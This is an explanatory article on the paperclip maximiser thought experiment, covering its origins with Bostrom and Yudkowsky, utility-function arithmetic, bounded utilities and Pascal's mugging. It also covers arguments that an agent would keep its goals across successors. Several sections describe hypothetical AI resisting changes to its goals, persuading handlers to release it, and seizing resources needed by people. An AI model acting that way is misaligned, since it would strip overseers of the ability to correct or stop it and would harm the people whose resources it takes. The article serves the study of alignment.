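# Paperclip maximisers: agents that value only one outcome, and whether their successors would share that value

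## What is the paperclip maximiser, and where does it come from?

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial agent that ranks every possible future only by the number of paperclips in it, and always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. Philosophers and AI researchers use this thought experiment to ask what a very capable machine would do if it wanted something that people find worthless, and whether it would keep wanting that thing as it rewrote its own program or built other machines to carry on its work.

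The example dates from 2003 or earlier. It came from either Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, or Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They drew different lessons from it, which still causes confusion.

### Bostrom's scenario

The standard version comes from Bostrom's short paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper is about superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He mentions paperclips twice, first when warning readers not to expect humanlike motives from machines. He argues that a superintelligence could have the overriding goal of serving humanity, with no desire to free itself. It could also have a sole goal that is "completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and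 it would then resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal.

The second mention comes in a passage on how a project to build a superintelligence might go wrong. Well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system, so its top goal is making paperclips. It turns first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

Bostrom wrote little more about the paperclip maximiser in 2003. The scenario also requires a machine powerful enough that people can't simply switch it off, and he explains elsewhere in the paper how it might have that power. He argues that the first superintelligence might well have no rival, so it could kill other agents, persuade them to behave differently or block their interference. Even a machine on an isolated computer that could communicate only by text might persuade its handlers to let it out.

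Bostrom wanted the builders of superintelligence to give it a philanthropic top goal. He thought that building it soon, and with great care, would probably lower the total risk to humanity, because it could help against other dangers, such as the use of nanotechnology in war.

### The terms, with one small choice

A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If a person's preferences fitted such a function at all, the number would depend on many things, including health, friends and the weather. In a *single-outcome utility function* (sometimes called "single-valued"), only one feature of the world affects the number. For the paperclip maximiser, that feature is paperclips.

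Suppose the agent runs a workshop with one coil of wire and an old press. It can use the press as it stands, which is certain to yield 1,000 paperclips. Or it can rebuild the press first. The rebuild has a 60% chance of working, in which case the coil yields 2,500 paperclips, and a 40% chance of wrecking the press, in which case it yields none. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

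- use the old press: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000
- rebuild the press: 0.6 × 2,500 + 0.4 × 0 = 1,500

The agent rebuilds, and it would still do so if rebuilding would poison the stream behind the workshop, because the second sum would still be 1,500. The stream could change the decision only by affecting the number of paperclips, for instance if inspectors might close the workshop over the pollution.

Paperclips are this agent's *final goal*, which it wants for its own sake. A better press is an *instrumental goal*, which it wants because it helps to achieve the final one. If the agent learned that the rebuild was sure to fail, it would stop wanting a better press but would still want paperclips just as much.

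The agent could also make more paperclips from the wire by rewriting its own planning software, or by building a second machine to run the workshop. A *successor* is a later version of the agent after it has changed itself, or a new agent that it builds to carry on its work. *Self-modification* is when an agent changes its own program. The utility function is part of the program, so the agent could in principle change that too. *Goal preservation* means acting so that one's successors keep one's present final goals. Bostrom later named it goal-content integrity. The machine in the 2003 scenario already shows a form of it by resisting any change of goal. Bostrom's explanation is that an agent with a new goal would be less likely to achieve the old one.

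There is more than one way to count "as many paperclips as possible". The most careful definition is in Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry that Yudkowsky and others wrote for a reference site on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). It defines the utility function as linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. "Linear" means that the millionth paperclip adds as much as the first if it lasts as long. By this measure, 600 rustproof paperclips that last twenty years (12,000 paperclip-years) score higher than 1,000 cheap ones that last ten (10,000). An agent that counted only paperclips *manufactured*, which is how Bostrom phrased the goal, would choose the cheap ones. It would also have a reason to melt down finished paperclips and make new ones from the metal, since each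 new one would add to the count.

According to the same entry, the agent only has to prefer, out of any two actions whose consequences it has worked out, the one from which it expects more paperclips. It does not have to find the best possible action, so a paperclip maximiser can be ignorant, slow, or wrong about how presses work.

### Two readings of the story

In the popular account, people give the paperclip maximiser its goal. *Let's make paperclips!*, by Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes a thought experiment about poorly specified AI in which people give a capable system the single objective of making paperclips, and it takes the resources they need to live. In other retellings, the machine runs a paperclip factory. Researchers call this kind of error an outer alignment failure, meaning that the designers specified the wrong goal.

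Paperclips are a slightly odd illustration of it, since it is hard to imagine designers who would want nothing else. A more natural example appears in *Squiggle maximizer (formerly paperclip maximizer)*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. Designers want people to be happy, use smiles as the measure of happiness, and get a machine that rearranges every human face into a smile.

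Yudkowsky explains what he originally meant in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), MIRI's transcript of a podcast with the writer Sam Harris. As he remembers it, he was answering people who thought humans had no business constraining minds smarter than their own, because such minds would surely create something worthwhile, even if nobody could say in advance what. He replied that a superintelligence might end up with a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happens to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. Others added the factory later, as they passed the story on. He dislikes the factory version because he thinks the first general AI will come from a research laboratory that is trying to build one, where people are "not dumb enough" to tell it to make paperclips. He worries that it is technically hard to get a chosen goal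 into a machine and keep it there, so the machine ends up pursuing something arbitrary.

LessWrong's wiki describes this second reading as an inner alignment failure, in which the designers aim for one goal but the processes inside the AI produce another that looks arbitrary to humans. In current systems, this could happen during training, which automatically adjusts a network's internal numbers until its behaviour scores well. The designers choose how behaviour is scored, but they do not write the goal, if any, that the finished network pursues.

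The paperclips in this version are molecular in scale. If a utility function counts objects of a certain shape regardless of size, an agent with a limited stock of matter will make each object as small as the function allows. A steel paperclip weighs about a gram and contains roughly 10²² atoms. If a thousand atoms are enough to make an object that the function counts, the metal in one office paperclip makes about 10¹⁹ of them. Because nobody would recognise these objects as paperclips, the wiki's editors renamed their entry "squiggle maximizer".

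The new name makes the second reading clearer but the first more confusing. Better instructions would prevent the first failure, where a machine fills warehouses with usable paperclips because somebody ordered paperclips. They wouldn't prevent a machine from filling space with molecular squiggles because its training went wrong. Bostrom attributes the failure to a "big mistake in designing its goal system", which could mean that the designers chose a bad goal or that a bug gave the machine a goal nobody chose. In his paper, nobody asks for paperclips, and factories appear only as what the machine turns the Earth into.

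Which reading is right also affects how the agent could pass its goal on to a successor. If programmers wrote the goal down, the agent can copy that part of its program. A goal that emerged from training may not exist as a distinct part of the program, and the agent could be as unsure as its makers about exactly what it wants.

### Who thought of it first

The earliest known use is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for enthusiasts of future technology. He wrote about hostile AIs with no human qualities beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", and added that this seems stupid to us only because we judge it with our whole moral make-up. Bostrom's paper comes from a conference held in Baden-Baden from 28 July to 2 August that year, and seems to have appeared on his website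 within days of the conference ending.

Four and a half months is a short gap, and authors usually submit conference papers well ahead, so Bostrom may have written his before March. He cites two works by Yudkowsky, so he was reading him, but he credits nobody with the paperclip example.

Yudkowsky himself is cautious about claiming the example. When Harris asked him in 2018 whether it was Bostrom's, he answered "As far as I know, it's me", but added that it could still be Bostrom's. He said someone had searched the archives of the most likely mailing list for him, and that if the idea started there, he was the first to say "paperclips". In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find the original message, which he remembered as describing a loss of control over an AI's utility function that ends in tiny paperclip-shaped molecules. Nobody seems to have found it.

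LessWrong's wiki editors have also changed whom they credit with the idea. According to the edit history, the entry first credited Bostrom, then conversations between him and Yudkowsky around 2003, and finally Yudkowsky's mailing-list post.

On this evidence, Yudkowsky has the better claim to the word. His claim about the original meaning depends on his memory, because the March 2003 message describes an AI that makes paperclips without end and doesn't mention molecules or a random utility function. It is also possible that the two men came up with the example in conversation and that neither now knows whose it was.

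### What the story claims

The thought experiment involves two claims. The first is that a machine could combine great intelligence with a pointless final goal. Bostrom simply stated in 2003 that this seems perfectly possible. Philosophers now call the general version of this claim the *orthogonality thesis*: however intelligent or unintelligent an agent is, it could have almost any final goal. Yudkowsky sketches how little the machine would need. It works out which course of action leads to the most paperclips, which is a question of fact, then takes that course, and repeats. The sketch leaves out the hard part, which is how a machine could get good answers to that question, but this would be equally hard if the question were about curing diseases.

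The other claim is that the agent would do enormous harm without malice, as a builder might kill the ants on a building site. The economics site Econlib (2016) published a summary of the case for worrying about AI, along with a sceptic's replies. According to the summary, people are made of atoms that could become paperclips, so every person left alive means fewer paperclips.

Yudkowsky remarked to Harris that newcomers tend to doubt one half of the story or the other. People who respect intelligence don't see why something so clever would spend its time on paperclips. People who think of computers as lifeless things that do as they are told accept the paperclips but doubt that the machine could become powerful. Harris recalled the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson telling him that if an AI made too many paperclips, he would unplug it or shoot it. That objection addresses Bostrom's supposition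 about power, not the claim about goals. LessWrong's entry weakens the supposition slightly by suggesting that a system of fairly modest general intelligence might take over through some narrow trick in a society that had already handed most of its work to machines.

Neither claim is a prediction that anyone will build a paperclip maximiser. According to LessWrong's entry, paperclips served as the example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because paperclips, unlike a cure for cancer or victory in a war, stir no feelings. People often use the term more loosely. According to a comment on Arbital's entry, those who say a faulty AI will "become a paperclip maximizer" often mean only that it will pursue some goal not very close to what humans want, with results just as worthless to them as a universe of paperclips. This is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's because it is about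 how AI projects are likely to turn out, and a thought experiment about what is possible cannot support it. That would require evidence about how closely the goals of real systems match those their designers intended.

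## What follows from valuing only one outcome?

The utility function of a paperclip maximiser is short enough to write out in full. If N is the number of paperclips in a possible future, then

U = N

On Arbital's definition, where a paperclip counts for more the longer it lasts, U is instead the sum of N over every second until the universe ends. Both versions leave out everything that isn't a paperclip. One could write the omissions in, as U = N + 0 × human welfare + 0 × forests + 0 × whales, and go on adding zeros for as long as one could think of things to list. (Both versions also assume that the agent can always tell what a paperclip is, which could fail if its picture of physics changed.)

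Utilities matter only for comparing outcomes. An agent with U = 10N + 7 would make the same choices as one with U = N, because stretching or shifting the whole scale never changes which action has the highest average utility. So it makes little sense to ask whether the agent wants paperclips *a lot*, since its utility function includes no other goal to compare that desire with.

A paperclip maximiser can give something zero weight and still pursue it as an instrumental goal, because it leads to more paperclips. Arbital's list of such goals includes matter, energy, technology for colonising galaxies and whatever science that technology requires. Arun adds interplanetary missions, enough intelligence to coordinate the work, and perhaps play and art to keep the machines thinking creatively. He suspects that such a world would be "surprisingly rich", and it might be, but only for as long as these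 activities led to more paperclips.

A paperclip maximiser must also value everything other than paperclips at exactly zero, because even a small error can change what it does. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that earns M points for reaching a goal but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The agent can also stay as long as it likes at a stepping stone, which is useful only for reaching the goal. If the designers mistakenly make the stepping stone worth M/20 points, the agent's best policy is to stay there, because M/20 at every step adds up to more than M once in a long while. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that also valued wire slightly might never bend it into paperclips.

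### Dividing a hundred units

Suppose the agent controls 100 units of resources and can use each one to produce one unit of paperclips (p), human welfare (w) or forests (f). If its utility function is U = p, moving a unit of resources from welfare or forests to paperclips always raises U by 1, so the agent puts all 100 units into paperclips.

Now suppose that healthy human workers make the presses run better, so that the number of paperclips is p × (1 + w/50). The agent's best plan is to spend 25 units on people and 75 on paperclips, which yields 112.5 paperclips instead of 100. Someone watching might conclude that it cared about the workers. But if robots replaced them, welfare would stop affecting output and the agent would move the 25 units back to paperclips.

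Giving the agent a second value may fix this, depending on how the two values combine. The table shows the best division under five functions for the earlier simple case, without the workers.

| Utility function | Paperclips | Welfare | Forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| p + 0.9w | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| p + 1.1w | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| log p + log w + log f | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ |
| 98 log p + log w + log f | 98 | 1 | 1 |

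The agent with U = p + 0.9w values human welfare at nine-tenths the rate of paperclips, yet devotes no resources to it. Moving a unit of resources from paperclips to welfare would gain 0.9 and lose 1, and this holds for every unit because the weights are constant. If the weight on welfare rose to 1.1, the agent would devote all its resources to welfare and make no paperclips.

Logarithms behave differently because they rise steeply at first and then flatten. When p is large, one more unit adds only about 1/p to log p. An agent that had put 60 units into paperclips and 20 into each of the others would gain by moving units out of paperclips until the three were equal. Even the agent in the last row, which weights paperclips 98 times as heavily as forests, puts one unit into forests.

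The agents also respond differently to new technology. If a better press doubled the paperclips from each unit of resources, the agent with U = p + 1.1w would switch all 100 units from people to paperclips. The agents with logarithmic functions wouldn't change their split, since log 2p is log p plus a constant. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes a similar problem in ethics, that of weighing a population's total wellbeing against its average. A constant exchange rate that looks sensible for today's population could make the average practically irrelevant once technology allowed a much larger population.

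Even with constant weights, the best division of resources may be a mixture if each use has diminishing returns. But *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a restaurant agent that cares about both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer meals, and the possible combinations form a curve. Every point on the curve is best under some trade-off between the two aims, including the end where the agent sacrifices satisfaction completely. The agent could therefore serve terrible food even though its designers gave it both of the values they intended.

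According to *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024), a weighted sum of objectives can always be rewritten as a single reward function, so it has no advantage over using one reward from the start. One alternative in the paper scores an outcome by whichever objective is doing worst. That rule also divides 100 units equally among three uses.

### Leaving something out

None of these functions protects a value that is missing from it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically what happens to such a value. A human cares about L features of the world but can describe only J of them to a robot, where J is less than L. The human's utility rises with every feature. Resources are limited, and at the limit, more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a minimum value. The robot maximises a utility function that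 rises with each of the J listed features and does not depend on the others.

Their opening theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unlisted feature will be at its lowest possible value. The robot would not stop while the forests, which are unlisted, were above their minimum, because it could still score higher by taking a little from them and giving it to a listed feature.

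Pushing an unlisted feature down to its floor may be harmless if the floor is a comfortable one. The main theorem gives two conditions under which the robot will eventually push the human's utility down to any given level, however low, or below it. First, an unlisted feature must have a low enough floor. Second, for every level of utility, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good must be *compact*, meaning it includes its own edges and doesn't stretch off to infinity. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This second condition holds, under some technical assumptions, when each further gain in a feature matters less and less relative to the resources it takes up. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete goal that a robot could pursue to the limit while the human's utility kept returning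 to some fixed level.

The example of the hundred units shows why the floor matters. Suppose the human's utility is log p + log w + log f, using natural logarithms, and the robot's is only log p + log w, so the robot has two of the three values exactly right. An equal split would give the human a utility of about 10.5. The robot instead puts about 50 units into paperclips, about 50 into welfare and as little as possible into forests. If the forests cannot fall below a hundredth of a unit, the human's utility is about 3.2. With a floor of a millionth of a unit it is about −6, and with no floor it has no lower limit.

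A paperclip maximiser is the extreme case of this model, with J = 1, but the theorem applies equally to a robot that lacks only one of a thousand values.

In the paper's example, the designers of a content-recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Their utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best possible state is 5 of each, for a total of 20. The designers tell the system only about revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Total utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops below where it started, and the same happens whichever two features they choose. If no feature can go below zero, though, the loss is limited. The system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement, for a total of 14.1 out of a possible 20.

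The model also assumes that the features all compete for the same resources and that nobody changes the robot's goal once it starts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing this setup can help. If the robot had to keep every unlisted feature constant, then with a suitable utility function any gain in its score would be a gain for the human, but this is hard to arrange when nobody has the full list. The human could also keep revising the goal so that it always covered the features that currently mattered most for the resources they used. This guarantees some improvement, as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the human to react. If it might be wasteful, the only safe choice is to turn it off immediately. This approach also requires a robot that lets people revise its goal, and Bostrom's machine would resist them.

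In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) avoid the assumption, which may seem odd, that a human's utility can fall forever. In their model the true value of any outcome lies between −1 and 1. They compare an untrained humanoid robot, which falls over and does little harm, with a superintelligent robot that rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They set a safety threshold between the values of these two results and call anything below it a catastrophe. They prove that a very capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes can stay above the threshold only if the goal contains a great deal of information about what its designers want. Roughly, the designers must supply the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the agent needs on its list. The agent needs more than one because most of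 them will turn out to be unattainable.

Marklund and colleagues think this is hopeless. They suggest that designers would need to supply millions or billions of terabytes of information for an agent that maintains a company's software. Their formula gives much smaller figures with milder inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, a term of 0.01 for pursuing an arbitrary goal and a one-in-a-billion chance of attaining any particular outcome, the minimum is about 2.3 billion bits, which would fit on a CD. The agent might need more than this minimum, but the theorem by itself doesn't settle whether the task is impossible. Its proof also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version allows designers to generalise within groups of similar outcomes, though not between groups. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a suitably limited agent can do better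 than the useless machine even when its designers supply very little information.

Maximising an imperfect measure ruins the goal it stands for in some cases but not in others. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) models a measure as the true goal plus an error. In the "strong" case, the goal falls to its minimum as the measure rises, while in another case the measure stays informative however high it gets, and the goal reaches its maximum. Maximising paperclips ends badly for forests because both need the same land and energy.

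### Tiny chances of vast numbers

Because U = N has no upper limit, the agent will accept a gamble with any chance of winning, however small, if the prize is large enough. For example, it would choose a one-in-a-million chance of two billion paperclips over 1,000 paperclips for certain, because the gamble has an expected utility of 2,000. It would do so even though it would end up with nothing 999,999 times in a million.

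The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that utilities should be bounded, meaning that they never exceed some fixed limit. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises his argument that a person with unbounded utilities would give up a long and happy life for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently wonderful prize. A swindler could exploit a paperclip maximiser with unbounded utilities in the same way. He asks for a box of paperclips today and promises 10³⁰ paperclips tomorrow. If the agent finds this too unlikely, he can promise more, and the trick fails only if the agent's trust in him falls at least as fast as his promises grow. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

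The expected utility may not exist. Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 1/2 chance of yielding 2 paperclips, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on for ever. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the sum never stops growing. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) gives a short proof that the same problem arises for every untried action if the agent is sufficiently open-minded. Such an agent gives some probability above zero to every hypothesis about its environment that a computer program could express and that fits what it has seen so far. These probabilities may shrink as the agent goes down the list of programs, but they must stay above a positive lower limit set by some computable function.

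The prizes can grow faster than the probabilities shrink. As x increases, the largest output among the first x programs repeatedly overtakes any function a computer could calculate, including the one that limits how fast the probabilities shrink. So infinitely many hypotheses each contribute at least 1 to the sum, or at most −1 if the outcomes are bad. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function always gives finite expected utilities only if it is bounded. A count of paperclips is never negative, so on these assumptions every untried action would have infinite expected utility, and the agent would have no basis for choosing between them.

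*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the proof to agents that act and observe repeatedly, but only if their utility depends on what they perceive. De Blanc admits that this may be his most questionable assumption, and compares it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families instead of about their families. The proof therefore doesn't cover the standard paperclip maximiser, which wants paperclips to exist, including ones it will never see. De Blanc thinks it may be possible to extend the argument to some utility functions of that kind.

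An agent could also avoid this problem by considering fewer hypotheses. If it were certain that the universe had only enough matter for some fixed number of paperclips, its averages would all be finite, but it would have to keep that belief whatever it observed. De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy may be a bounded utility function.

Ethical theories that add up value across the whole future have the same difficulty. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson finds that it arises even if infinitely valuable outcomes are impossible. He considers replacing expected value with a risk-sensitive theory, but doesn't endorse this.

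### Putting a ceiling on the score

A bounded function can keep rising forever. For example, U = N / (N + 1,000,000) gets closer and closer to 1 without reaching it. More paperclips are always better under this function, so an agent with it would still put all 100 units into paperclips. But it would gamble very differently. With a million paperclips, its utility is 0.5, so even an enormous prize would add less than 0.5. The agent would give up at most about two paperclips for a one-in-a-million chance of such a prize.

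Other utility functions peak at a finite number of paperclips. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (2024) applies the economic idea of diminishing marginal utility, in which each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. Beyond some point, more paperclips serve no purpose and take up storage space, so each one makes things worse. For example, U = 200N − N², where N is the number of paperclips, is highest at N = 100.

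Bostrom argued in his book *Superintelligence* that an agent that wants only a fixed number of paperclips might not stop after making them. A reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 12*, gives his example of an agent that only wants to make ten. Suppose its utility, U, is 1 if there are at least ten paperclips and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the probability that there are at least ten. After apparently making them, the agent might be 99.9% sure that it had succeeded, since its sensors could be faulty or it could have miscounted. Building better instruments and counting again might raise that to 99.99%, while stopping would gain it nothing. U doesn't take into account the resources used for checking, so the agent could in principle use up a planet to become slightly more certain.

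The ceiling does make the agent more cautious. Once it is 99.99% sure it has its paperclips, it has at most 0.0001 left to gain, so it would reject any plan with more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of losing them. Seizing a planet from people who might fight back could easily carry a bigger risk. An agent with U = N has no such reason to hold back, because the planet would yield so many paperclips. A deadline would also help, because an agent that cared only about having ten paperclips at noon would have no use for instruments that arrived at one o'clock.

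One reader in the *Superintelligence 12* discussion proposed a better instruction: make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. He argued that a machine able to understand "make ten paperclips" should be able to understand the rest. Perhaps it should, but an agent with all of that in its utility function would care about much more than paperclips. Another commenter suggested letting the agent settle for being, say, 95% certain that it had made them. That removes its reason to keep checking, but the rule still allows a plan that uses up the planet, because such a plan would also pass the 95% test.

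## Why would such an agent want its successors to share its value?

U = N doesn't refer to the agent itself, so a paperclip maximiser gains no utility from surviving, staying the same or having successors that resemble it. If it cares what its successors want, it can only be because their goals affect the number of paperclips.

They usually do, and the argument for goal preservation needs little more than that:

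1. The agent ranks its options by its present utility function. It works out what future each option would lead to and counts the paperclips in that future.
2. A successor acts on its own goals, so what it wants affects how many paperclips there will be.
3. A successor that wants something else will make fewer paperclips than an otherwise identical successor that wants paperclips.
4. So, of two successors that differ only in their goals, the agent prefers the one that wants paperclips.

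The first premise is part of what it means to be a paperclip maximiser, and the second is hard to deny if the successor can do anything at all. The third is a generalisation with exceptions, for instance when other agents would reward a successor for wanting something else.

### The staple machine

Suppose the agent is about to replace itself and can choose between two successors. One values paperclips and would make 100 of them. The other values staples and is ten times as able, so it would make 1,000 staples but no paperclips.

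| | Paperclip successor | Staple successor |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips made | 100 | 0 |
| Staples made | 0 | 1,000 |
| Score by the agent's present utility function | 100 | 0 |
| Score by the successor's own utility function | 100 | 1,000 |

The agent chooses by its present utility function, so it picks the paperclip successor, which scores 100, over the staple machine, which scores 0. The staple machine's greater ability doesn't raise its score, which would still be 0 if it were a million times as able. If the agent planned to keep running and share a store of wire with its successor, a more able staple machine would be worse, because it would be better at getting the wire.

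The agent making the choice doesn't value staples, so it is a mistake to score each successor by that successor's own values. Scoring them that way makes the change look attractive in the bottom row, which seems to show that the agent could be ten times as successful if it wanted staples.

Comparing 1,000 with 100 doesn't make sense, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If the staple machine counted boxes of a thousand staples, its score would be 1. An agent that chose successors by their own scores would build a machine that counts atoms instead of the staple machine. Atoms are already plentiful, so that successor would get an enormous score without making anything.

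### Where the argument comes from

In 2003, Bostrom used this argument to reassure people that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately get rid of its friendliness. An agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time, so a friendly machine would not choose to become unfriendly, just as a real friend would not try to become someone who wants to hurt you. For the same reason, nobody could persuade a paperclip maximiser to want something better.

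The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gives a more general version of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He describes several "drives", by which he means tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless their designers explicitly counteract them. One is to protect their utility functions from modification. He illustrated this with a chess-playing robot in a talk that year, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). If the robot makes its algorithms more efficient, it will play better for the rest of its existence, but the damage from a subtle, accidental change to its goals will last just as long. So it has good reason to study itself before it changes anything, and to write its goals down clearly, because later versions will want to rewrite themselves too.

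Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist changes its goal to burning them. The agent then works against its old goal, which is worse than neglecting it. He argues that AI systems will generally keep their utility functions because the best way to maximise your utility is "to maximize your utility, not some other utility". He doubts that designers could prevent self-modification by making a system averse to changing its own code, because the system might build other agents to run the changed code for it. Rewriting itself and building a successor would then achieve the same thing, and the system would want either one to serve its present goal.

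An agent may also resist being given a second goal, even if it keeps the first. According to Omohundro's later *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the chess robot would resist attempts to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. How much a paperclip maximiser would lose depends on how the two goals combine. A successor with the utility function p + 0.9w, where p is paperclips and w is human welfare, would still put all its resources into paperclips, so the agent has no immediate objection to it. But a 12% improvement in the technology for producing welfare would make the successor give up paperclips altogether, and a careful agent would take that into account.

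*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) extends the 2003 reasoning to agents with a wide range of final goals, and this is the version philosophers now discuss most. Bostrom doesn't apply it to instrumental goals, because an intelligent agent will often change those as it learns.

Bostrom also thinks goal preservation is in a sense more fundamental than survival. People tend to assume the opposite because they usually value survival for its own sake. A program that can copy itself or move between machines has less need to protect any particular machine. A paperclip maximiser would let someone melt down its hardware to make one more paperclip if an equally good copy with the same goal could carry on elsewhere.

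In Yudkowsky's version of the argument, from Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and refuses it, because he expects that taking it would lead him to murder people, and he doesn't want people to be murdered. Yudkowsky argues that, by the same logic, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser will by default reject any change that would stop it wanting paperclips, and will build only agents with similar utility functions.

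The example is slightly misleading because Gandhi has other reasons to refuse the pill. He might think it shameful to want to kill people, even if he never acted on it. He would probably refuse the pill even if he were going to spend the rest of his life alone on an island. But a paperclip maximiser stranded forever without any metal, and unable to influence anything elsewhere, would have no reason to refuse a pill that made it want staples.

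Arbital's entry also distinguishes wanting to keep a goal from being able to keep it. An agent must understand how its code affects the world before it can see why changing its goal matters. Even then, it may not know how to improve itself without altering what it wants. It would make a safe improvement if it could find one, but until then it can keep its goal only by being very cautious about changing itself.

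### What kind of goal the argument needs

An agent has reason to want its successors to share its goal only if that goal concerns the time when they will act. For example, an agent might care only about how many paperclips it makes before midnight tonight. If two plans would each produce 100 by then, it has no reason to prefer either, even if one would turn it into a staple maker at midnight. An agent that also cared about tomorrow's paperclips would choose the plan that left its goal unchanged.

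The goal must also be about the world, not only about the agent's own state. A commenter in *to what degree do we have goals*, a LessWrong discussion, says he wouldn't press a button that removed his desire for peace on earth, because he wants there to be peace. But if he "wanted" heroin, he would happily press a button that removed that desire. Similarly, Omohundro points out that if the chess robot's goal is to increase the number in an internal register that records its wins, it can change the number without playing. A paperclip maximiser wants actual paperclips, so it gains nothing by removing its desire for them or by writing a large number in its memory.

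The same argument applies to agents with more than one value. Consider an agent with the utility function log p + log w + log f, where p stands for paperclips, w for welfare and f for forests. A successor that cared about paperclips and welfare but not forests would leave almost nothing for forests, which is a large loss under the agent's present utility function. The agent therefore prefers a successor with all three of its values, just as a paperclip maximiser prefers one that wants paperclips.

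*Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, also finds that the argument applies widely. It uses decision theory to work out what agents would do if their desires were chosen at random, and finds a bias towards preserving those desires. This is only a bias, so some agents may still do better by changing their desires.

### What having only one value adds

Some critics think that such arguments depend on an unrealistic picture of an agent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that they tend to assume a unified optimiser whose one overriding goal determines all its instrumental goals. It argues that an agent with many goals has to make trade-offs and compromises, or even choose partly at random. It adds that obsession with a single goal such as paperclips would confine an AI system to a very small niche.

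The argument can still hold for agents that make trade-offs. The agent that values paperclips, welfare and forests trades them off against each other, and its utility function specifies how. The criticism is stronger against agents whose values don't combine into a stable ranking. If an agent's preferences shift from one hour to the next, it may have no settled view about which successor would be better.

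Omohundro expects advanced systems to get rid of such inconsistencies. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving between them forever without ending up anywhere better, and others could take advantage of this. A system that could examine its own design would try to remove these weaknesses before anyone exploited them, as long as doing so didn't take too many resources. But this reason to become consistent doesn't determine which of its conflicting values it would keep.

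When an agent has several values, what is good for one may be bad for the whole set. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes this point about self-preservation, noting that staying in operation may help an agent achieve one of its goals but may not help with all of them taken together. The same is true of goal preservation. Suppose an agent values paperclips but also values letting its owner decide what it should want. If the owner asks it to switch to staples, keeping its present goals would be good for paperclips but would go against its other value. A paperclip maximiser never faces this conflict, because its only standard is whether something leads to more paperclips.

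Inner conflict can also lead an agent to change its values without outside pressure. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes people torn between spite and a wish for harmony, some of whom choose harmony as they grow wiser. An AI with several strange drives would also have to resolve the conflicts between them, using its current idea of what counts as a flaw. For example, it might start with something like human curiosity and then decide to replace it with a more efficient calculation of what new information is worth.

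A paperclip maximiser has no such conflicts to resolve. It could still replace its curiosity with a calculation, but it wanted to be curious only because that led to more paperclips, so its final goal would stay the same. It also has no wishes about its own character. A person may welcome a change of values because they want to become more compassionate, but U = N gives no weight to what sort of agent makes the paperclips.

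The argument that an agent would want its successors to share its values seems more obvious for paperclip maximisers than for people. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that humans have competing drives and ideals that change with their circumstances, and may not have a top goal, so his reasoning doesn't necessarily apply to them. In 2012 he added that people often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know precisely what those values are. That explanation wouldn't apply to a paperclip maximiser that knows its own utility function.

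### The timing problem

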